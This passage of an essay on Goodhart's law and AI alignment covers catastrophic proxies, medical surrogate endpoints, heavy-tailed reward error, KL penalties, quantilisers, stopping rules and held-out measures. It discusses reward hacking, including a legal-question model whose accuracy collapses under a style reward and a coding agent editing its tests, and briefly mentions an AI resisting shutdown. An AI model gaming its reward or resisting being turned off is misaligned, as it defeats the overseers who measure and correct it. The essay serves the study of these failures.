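| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

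The agent is right about three of the four states but wrongly ranks the crash above the other three. Suppose the trains crash 1% of the time under ordinary operation and the other three states are equally likely. One of the paper's optimisers follows the same formula as the best chatbot policy under a KL penalty, with k, the agent's power, in place of 1/λ. Under this optimiser, expected human value starts at 0.66, rises to 0.81 when k is 10, then falls to 0.16 when k is 50 and to almost nothing when k is 100.

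The larger the system, the lower the error rate a safe test can allow. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, so a test that allows one error in a million could still pass an agent whose goal is a crash.

The result changes if people consider some states perfect. If two trains going straight were worth 1 instead of 0.9, the crash would only tie with that state, and the optimiser above would end up going straight 97% of the time. For values to be catastrophic under every method of optimisation, they must be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst state. If m of n states are perfect, and people distinguish at least three levels of value, catastrophic values can pass when β is at least (m + 1)/n. With 30 perfect states out of 100, that takes 31 errors instead of one.

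This tolerance is partly due to the strict definition. A railway whose trains crash 3% of the time is unsafe, but the agent's values don't count as catastrophic because a different outcome was just as good by its own standards.

### Errors between the samples

The second model in the same paper describes a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Training guarantees that the agent's values rarely differ from people's by more than a set tolerance at states drawn from some smooth sampling distribution. Some catastrophic proxy still meets this guarantee, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. Cross and colleagues build one by adding a narrow spike to people's own values at the worst state, with small adjustments elsewhere so that the spike is the only maximum. They can make the spike too thin for sampling to detect, much as a correlation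 can fail to reveal a one-in-a-million outcome.

A guarantee that holds at every state is far more useful. Suppose the proxy g is within α of the true value f wherever the optimiser can go. Let b be the best reachable state and c the one with the highest proxy score. Then

f(c) ≥ g(c) − α ≥ g(b) − α ≥ f(b) − 2α

The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle one holds because c has the highest proxy score. With an α of 0.05, maximising the proxy loses at most 0.1 of value, so it can leave people worse off than before only if they were already within 0.1 of the best they could have. Nobody can establish such a limit by sampling, though, because it has to cover states that no one has seen.

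Cross and colleagues admit that their spiked proxy is unnatural, and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate that likelihood, they would need to know which value functions training tends to produce. Assuming a general bias towards simple functions isn't enough, because the answer depends heavily on how one measures simplicity. Still, something like a spike does occur in practice, for example when a reward model gives its highest score to a rare and bad kind of answer.

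The paper's third model covers proxies that rise with every feature people care about but trade them off at the wrong rate. Maximising such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no feature can increase without another decreasing. But for every point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads there or very close to it, so the outcome could be about as bad as the worst point on the frontier.

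Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 10, the squares of the scores can sum to at most 100, and the owner values the sum of the two scores. The best achievable value is then 14.1. If both scores are now 6, the restaurant is worth 12 to her. Maximising a proxy that weights meals 100 times as heavily as satisfaction brings meals to almost 10 and satisfaction to 0.1, for a value of 10.1. This proxy failure is limited, because no proxy that includes both features can push the value below 10, whereas the worst state, with no meals and no satisfaction, is worth 0.

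A complete list of features therefore limits the damage in this example. Under this model, total catastrophe requires an odd-shaped set of possibilities, in which some state is neither better on every count nor worse on every count than any other state.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Ordering and closeness are both comparisons of scores with values, and neither accounts for how the optimiser raised the score. Medical researchers have had to consider this problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover may take years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

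Doctors knew that patients with irregular heartbeats starting in the heart's lower chambers had almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats very effectively. US regulators approved them and a similar drug for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms before anyone had tested whether the drugs saved lives. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took one of the three.

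The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested the drugs on people who had survived a heart attack. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia itself killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had prescribed them to prevent.

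*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the CAST trial's result but argues that doctors later applied it too broadly, to heart conditions that the trial never studied. Evidence that a surrogate fails is also specific to the patients and treatments tested.

Fleming and DeMets summarised the lesson as "A correlate does not a surrogate make." A surrogate may be a by-product of the disease with no influence on the outcome. The disease may also do harm by routes that the treatment doesn't touch, or the treatment may work by routes that don't affect the surrogate. Most importantly, in their view, a treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. For instance, 50 trials of diets and drugs lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, however, another drug,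 simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice had already proposed a test for surrogates. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted a trial that finds no effect on the surrogate to be valid evidence of no effect on the true outcome, and the reverse. His main requirement is that the surrogate capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. In simplified form,

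P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate readings, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their estimate of the risk of the outcome. The surrogate must also help predict that outcome.

A proxy is safe to maximise only if it doesn't matter how it is satisfied. Hibbard's smiles fail this test because it matters a great deal whether a joke or a wire produced the smile. Proof checking passes, since a valid proof shows that the theorem is true however the proof was found.

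Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Smoking records might be a good surrogate for lung cancer when comparing anti-smoking campaigns, but they would be useless for comparing drugs that prevent cancer. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard, and pointed to a large prevention trial that had improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

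Prentice's criterion is harder to meet for an AI optimiser than for a medical trial. A trial compares a few known treatments, so researchers can examine each one. An optimiser searches many ways to raise the proxy, and the criterion has to hold for all of them, including any that nobody has thought of. The hospital algorithm did not have this problem because it could only sort patients.

### The surrogate paradox

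It might seem sufficient that the surrogate really does cause the outcome. Suppose a drug makes heart rhythms more regular, a regular rhythm helps people survive, and the drug does nothing else. It can still kill more people than it saves. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce a numerical example that Hua Chen and colleagues published in 2007. For 1,000 patients, it works out as follows:

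| Patients | Regular rhythm without the drug | Regular rhythm with the drug | Change in survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 who need a regular rhythm to survive | 294 | 237 | −56 |
| 700 who hardly need one | 14 | 693 | +7 |
| All 1,000 | 308 | 930 | −49 |

Among the 300, a regular rhythm raises the chance of survival from 0% to 98%. Among the 700, it raises it from 98% to 99%. A regular rhythm therefore helps both groups, and raises survival by 30 percentage points on average. The drug gives a regular rhythm to 622 more people, but most of them gain almost nothing from it, and it takes a regular rhythm away from 57 people who cannot survive without it. This is called the *surrogate paradox*. A chatbot could similarly raise average approval by pleasing many contented users while failing a few in a crisis.

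*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

1. With or without the treatment, people with a better surrogate reading tend to have better outcomes.
2. The treatment raises the whole distribution of surrogate readings. For any level one picks, at least as many people exceed it as before.
3. Among people with the same reading, those who had the treatment do no worse than those who didn't.

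The drug in the example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Among patients with an irregular rhythm, 97% survive without the drug and only 10% with it, because most of those who remain in this group when the drug is given are patients who needed a regular rhythm. CAST seems to have failed the third condition too, since it met the first two: irregular beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them.

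Researchers can check the third condition only by finding out what happened to people who took the new drug, and the surrogate was meant to spare them that wait. Yin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by assuming that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and that earlier research has measured how much the surrogate helps on average. The paradox is impossible if this benefit exceeds a threshold, which researchers can calculate from outcomes under the old treatment and surrogate readings under the new one. In the example, the threshold is about 37 percentage points and the benefit of a regular rhythm is only 30, so the method correctly does not rule out the paradox.

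A treatment that helps on average may still harm some of the people whose readings it improves. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) notes that a 2021 study derived limits on how many such people there can be.

### The specification trap

All of these conditions assume that there is a true utility or outcome for the proxy to track. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) disputes this for human values as a whole. He combines three philosophical claims to argue that no formal object, whether a reward function, a utility function or a written list of principles, can by itself keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable, meets new circumstances and acts more independently.

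- **Facts do not settle what ought to happen.** A person who chooses one answer over another may be acting on a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and more records of the same kind won't distinguish them.
- **Values have no common scale.** The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that goods such as liberty, equality and mercy conflict and that no single measure can rank them. A utility function assigns every outcome a place on one scale.
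- **AI systems change the world their values were written for.** Suppose designers train a system to be transparent, by which they mean that it explains its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" now has two meanings that nobody had needed to separate.

Spizzirri calls the combination a trap because each solution depends on the others. Designers can learn values from data only if people's values converge, and they can weigh conflicting values only with moral grounds that data cannot supply. Whatever they settle on will also go out of date.

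The third claim is the strongest, because it describes how a proxy that once worked can stop tracking the value it stands for. The first claim shows that designers need a moral premise from somewhere other than data, but not that they can't have a good one. A hospital that decides extra care should go to the sickest patients has adopted such a premise, and people can argue about it. The cost algorithm's main fault was in how it measured need.

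Spizzirri's argument from conflicting values would also imply that judges and parents cannot act well, which few people believe. He anticipates that designers might keep several objectives separate and leave some options unranked, but replies that a system still has to pick one option when it acts, and so has to weigh the values. Judges and parents have to do the same. If two options really are incomparable, choosing either one is not a mistake. The system only needs to avoid options that are clearly worse than another it could have chosen, which doesn't require a complete ranking.

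The best reply to Spizzirri's argument is that safety doesn't require a perfect representation of human values. If the proxy differs from the intended value by at most α in every state the optimiser can reach, maximising the proxy loses at most 2α compared with maximising the intended value itself. Spizzirri would have to show that the errors become large in the states AI systems reach. His examples make this plausible for a general assistant that spends years changing the society it works in, but give little reason to expect it for a system that proves fixed theorems or schedules trains for an afternoon.

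Spizzirri rejects regular updating because it only turns a static trap into a moving one. That is true, but updates only need to keep the error small, and he gives no reason why the error must always grow faster than people can correct it. He prefers to let values develop through interaction, as they do in children, but concedes that designers would still have to specify the training environment and the criteria for success. Those criteria would also be proxies, and a system could learn to satisfy them without acquiring the values. He makes a good case against giving a very capable system one fixed objective for everything, but he has not shown that formal objectives must fail in general.

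### What each condition requires a designer to know

| Condition | What the designer must know |
| --- | --- |
| The proxy is unhackable | Every policy the system could adopt, and which of any two is truly better |
| The error is small everywhere | The largest error in any state the optimiser can reach, including states nobody has tested |
| The proxy includes every feature | A complete list of what people value, and how bad the worst point on the Pareto frontier is |
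| The proxy meets Prentice's criterion | For every means of raising the score, that the score captures all of its effects on the value |
| The surrogate paradox cannot occur | Whom each means helps and harms, and how people with equal scores fare with and without it |

Neth's Actual Balance needs less information because it only requires comparing the present state with states that lack a feature the proxy omits. It identifies proxies that will fail, but it cannot certify that a proxy is safe.

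Designers usually can't establish the first two conditions for a powerful system, because tests only sample its policies and the states it could bring about. The causal conditions are more practical because designers can restrict the means, for example by fixing a theorem's statement before the search or stopping a coding agent from editing its tests. For means that nobody can list in advance, Fleming and DeMets' advice about drugs seems right. They recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments deserve a large trial, then judging those treatments, with rare exceptions, by whether patients live longer or feel better.

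## Limiting optimisation and revising the measure

Designers who cannot show that a proxy is safe can still limit how hard a system optimises it, or replace the proxy when it stops working. How well a limit works depends partly on how common the proxy's very large errors are.

### Light and heavy tails

Let P = U + E again, where E is the proxy's error. E has a *light tail* if errors quickly become rarer as they get larger, as in a normal distribution. It has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails, so extreme gains and losses are much more common than in a normal distribution.

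Suppose half of all outcomes are good (U = 1), half are bad (U = 0), and the error is independent of U. An optimiser keeps only outcomes that score above a threshold. The table shows what share of the kept outcomes are good under three kinds of error with similar spreads.

| Scores kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Above 1.5 | 99% | 88% | 96% |
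| Above 2 | 99.9% | 88% | 89% |
| Above 5 | 100% | 88% | 66% |
| Above 10 | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| Above 100 | 100% | 88% | 51% |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the exponential error has a mean of 0.5. The power-law error exceeds x with probability (0.5/x)³, for x above 0.5.)

A bad outcome reaches the same score as a good one only if its error is one point larger. With normally distributed errors, that extra point becomes less likely as the score rises. With power-law errors, an error above 100 is 97% as likely as one above 99, so a very high score gives almost no evidence about whether the outcome is good.

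In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved similar results for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With power-law error, average value rises at first as selection tightens, then falls back to what random choice would give. They also give a rough limit on selection: if the correlation between proxy and value is ρ, keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9, the top 14% for 0.99, and the top 1% for 0.99995.

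Heavy-tailed error can do harm when it is largest for the worst outcomes. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give an example in which value is never negative and averages 1, and outcomes of low value tend to have the largest errors. In one version, outcomes scoring above m have an average value of about 1/m² when m is large, which is about 0.0001 for m = 100.

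They also show that a weakening correlation is not always a bad sign. In the earlier model, where value and error were independent and normal, the correlation between proxy and value is 0.71 across all outcomes but only about 0.27 among those with a proxy score above 4. Yet the average value of those high-scoring outcomes is 2.2, compared with 0 overall.

Heavy tails may arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommender shows, and a proxy that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the correlation between proxy and true satisfaction was 0.8. However, the recommender with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this simple simulation as strong evidence about real recommenders.

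### Rare answers that a KL penalty misses

Chatbot developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty, which lowers a model's training score as its behaviour moves away from where it started. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the rewards of the starting model's answers have a heavy tail, a model can raise its average reward without limit while incurring almost no KL penalty.

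Suppose the starting model has a 1 in R³ chance of producing an answer with reward R. Each row of the table shows a way to raise the average reward by about 10.

| Reward of the rare answer | Chance before training | Chance after training | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The higher an answer's reward, the less often the model has to give it, so the KL divergence falls even though the answer was much rarer to begin with. If rewards instead followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average reward by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

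Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the model's true utility is no higher than before training, despite the huge rise in reward. It is a strong word for the model in the last row, which behaves normally 99.999% of the time. They also note that such models are only one way to score well, and that what training produces depends on the details of the training.

Their tests suggest that current reward models don't have this problem. The rewards that one open model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 chatbot outputs looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Outputting the highest-reward string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

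A proxy can still be unsafe when its error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if true utility has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Yet true reward eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the answer.

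Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can stop progress. Suppose U follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact, except that when U is between −1 and 1 it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all extremely high scores then come from this middle group, so selecting harder moves average U towards 1 and no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because outcomes near 1 need the smallest errors to score highly.)

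### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy does. In one example, average traffic speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. A policy that maximises average speed is reward hacking if it leaves commuters worse off than ordinary human driving does.

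A lower bound on true utility follows from this definition. Let r be the correlation, and measure changes in P and U in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let D be the *chi-squared divergence*. To calculate it, divide each outcome's new probability by its old one, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the reference policy's outcomes. Then:

1. The proxy splits into two parts, P = rU + √(1 − r²) Z, where Z has no correlation with U under the reference policy.
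2. No policy with divergence D can raise the average of Z by more than √D.
3. Any further rise in P must come from U, so

change in U ≥ (change in P − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

This is a reason to subtract a penalty proportional to √D from the proxy. In the earlier example, where the one-in-a-million strange outcome has a P of 100 and a U of −100, r is 0.98. A policy that always produces that outcome has a D of about a million, and the bound allows that U could fall to about −101. If the designers limit D to 1, any policy that raises the proxy by more than 0.2 standard deviations must also raise U.

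Chi-squared divergence also detects the rare answers that KL misses. D rises from 100,000 to 100 million down the rows of the KL table, while KL falls almost to zero.

The designer also has to choose whether to penalise changes in the agent's actions or in the states it reaches. As Kwa and colleagues report, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in how often the agent reaches each state. For example, a driver who steers a fraction of a degree further left at every moment barely changes each action but ends up in a different place.

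The bound's main weakness is that designers have to know r. In the example, designers who estimated r from a sample of past cases would probably miss the strange outcome and get exactly 1. The bound would then wrongly imply that every gain in the proxy is a gain in value.

### Choosing at random from the top 10%

A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without estimating a correlation. It ranks a reference policy's possible actions by proxy score, then picks at random from the top share q, weighting each action by its probability under that policy. With q = 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the reference policy. So for any harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference policy, even if the proxy ranks the most harmful actions first.

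Here is how this works for the strange outcome, if P and U otherwise follow a standard normal distribution:

| Share the system picks from | Chance of the strange outcome | Average true utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.26 |
| Top 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 2.92 |
| Top 0.001% | 1 in 10 | −6 |
| Top 0.0001% | Certain | −100 |

When the quantiliser picks from the top 10%, the strange outcome reduces average utility by only about 0.001. This protection sacrifices some value, since picking from the top 0.1% would have done better, but the designers could not have known that without knowing about the strange outcome.

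The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure any benefit. It is also useful only if the reference policy's expected harm is very small, because ten times a serious risk may be unacceptable. And it covers only a single choice. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely. The designers should therefore have it choose among complete plans, although these are harder to generate and rank.

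### When to stop

Another approach is to stop the optimiser before the proxy fails. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) tested a stopping rule based on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest. If designers know that this angle is at most θ degrees, the true reward cannot fall as long as the optimiser moves within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction. The rule stops the optimiser when the limits on what it can do force it to turn further than that.

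The same geometry applies to Neth's example, where the proxy counts happiness but not beauty and is 45 degrees from true utility. Starting from (3, 3), happiness can rise to 3.58 without reducing beauty. After that, each small gain in happiness reduces beauty by 1.5 times as much, which turns the path 56 degrees from the proxy's direction. The optimiser stops there with a utility of 6.58, instead of continuing until utility falls to 4.25.

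In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, stopping early prevented the failure every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops this early because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, including the least favourable one. Designers also have to find an upper limit on the angle without knowing the true reward, which seems about as hard as estimating the correlation.

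### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a second paper by Marklund's group, estimates how much information designers would have to give a very capable agent before it could safely maximise a fixed objective. It compares a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second would rearrange the world in ways that are probably disastrous. The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v that lies between the two robots' performance levels.

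Let w be slightly more than the average value that results from maximising a random objective. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any one specific outcome. For the agent to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

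The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because designers must write the objective before they know which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to identify safe outcomes for many different situations.

With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p at one in a billion, the bracket is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 billion bits. A human choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so designers would need at least 4 billion comparisons. The largest set in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues had 300,000 comparisons.

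Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals for a coding agent, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes. That seems too high, because the agent only needs to find some safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to identify one.

The theorem makes several strong assumptions:

- The objective is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes, not how the agent reached them.
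- The agent knows its environment and maximises the objective perfectly.
- What people value has no connection with what is attainable.
- The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad says nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because someone who learns that people hate one world without breathable air can reject all the others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, and argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. This is plausible for narrow groups, but an agent could nearly always reach some member of a group as broad as "worlds with breathable air". For groups like that, p is close to 1 and the bound becomes small.

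A less capable agent can manage with far less information. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better than acting without information. The agent stays close to policies that are already harmless, so the proxy only has to help it choose among them. They call this Goldilocks' law. The law holds only if some of those policies are better than others, and it does not specify the right level of pressure.

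Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will make the proxy fail. Their argument does not settle where to put that limit, but a quantiliser at least lets designers choose one by how much extra harm they would accept.

### Updating the proxy over time

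Designers can also keep optimising but change the proxy as conditions change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately, because it could destroy much of a good that the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from the omitted goods only what it needs to raise the proxy.

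The person chooses which features to include in the proxy by their *sensitivity*, the extra utility from spending one more unit of resources on a feature. In the content recommender, a small increase in a feature with value s takes about 2s units of resources per unit of utility, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement quality are at 1, with a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being are at 7, with a sensitivity of about 0.07. A proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality is therefore good for now. When all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum of 20. If the person turns the robot off then, utility never falls to 14.1.

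This works only if people check on the robot often relative to how fast it changes the world, and if it lets them change its proxy or turn it off. Even then, the method guarantees only an improvement. To guarantee the best possible state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have the robot hold every unmentioned feature constant while it trades the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive. In the example, the robot could first trade diversity for revenue until both were at 5, then well-being for engagement quality.

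Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature, because any of them may have to go into the proxy. They also need to know the sensitivities, which depend on true utility, and they wanted a proxy because such things are hard to measure. The robot must hold constant even features that nobody can measure. Finally, the guarantee assumes Compactness, which he already considers too strict.

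The objection about sensitivities seems a little too strong. Users may be able to say that they now want more variety and fewer advertisements, even if they cannot write a formula for their welfare. But Neth is right about unmeasured features, because a platform that cannot measure community well-being cannot tell whether its recommender is holding that well-being constant.

### Stopping when things get worse

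Neth proposes a more modest rule, under which designers start with the best proxy they have, stop when true utility begins to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. In his example, they would stop soon after utility reached 6.58. The rule does not guarantee any improvement, since a proxy may do damage from the start. The designers may also never reach the best state.

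The direction of change can still be hard to determine. Harm may appear only after a delay, during which the optimiser keeps running. A decline may also have another cause, such as a natural disaster or a hostile group, and stopping a useful system would then make matters worse. A company can partly address this by comparing users with a randomly chosen holdout group. But as the Facebook case showed, the comparison misses any harm that affects both groups.

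The rule also depends on people being willing and able to stop. Neth notes that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy, and that an AI system might resist being turned off. He thinks preventing such resistance is easier than finding an ideal proxy for every state.

### What a held-out measure can detect

Designers can look for a decline with a held-out measure. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) ran a small test of this in *Better Call Reward*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. They did not reward correct answers, but tracked accuracy separately.

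| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Answers with a clear yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The failure was visible early. Accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 of 476 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the reward rose. But someone using Neth's rule could not have been confident of the decline at step 30, because a drop of six points on 84 questions is only five answers and could easily be chance.

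The accuracy figures also did not explain what had gone wrong. The training records showed that responses had grown until they reached the length limit. The model was supposed to put its answer at the end, so the limit may have cut the answer off, or the model may have learned not to commit to one. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell which, and they trained only one model, once.

Two other checks were much less useful. A score meant to flag responses that merely looked lawyerly depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The other check tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names found after training passed, but the check could not show whether the cases existed. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy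 it monitors.

Even an independent measure is unlikely to detect rare harm in a small sample. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand responses, a test of 84 questions has only about an 8% chance of producing one. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 questions, or about 3 million if the failure happens once in a million responses.
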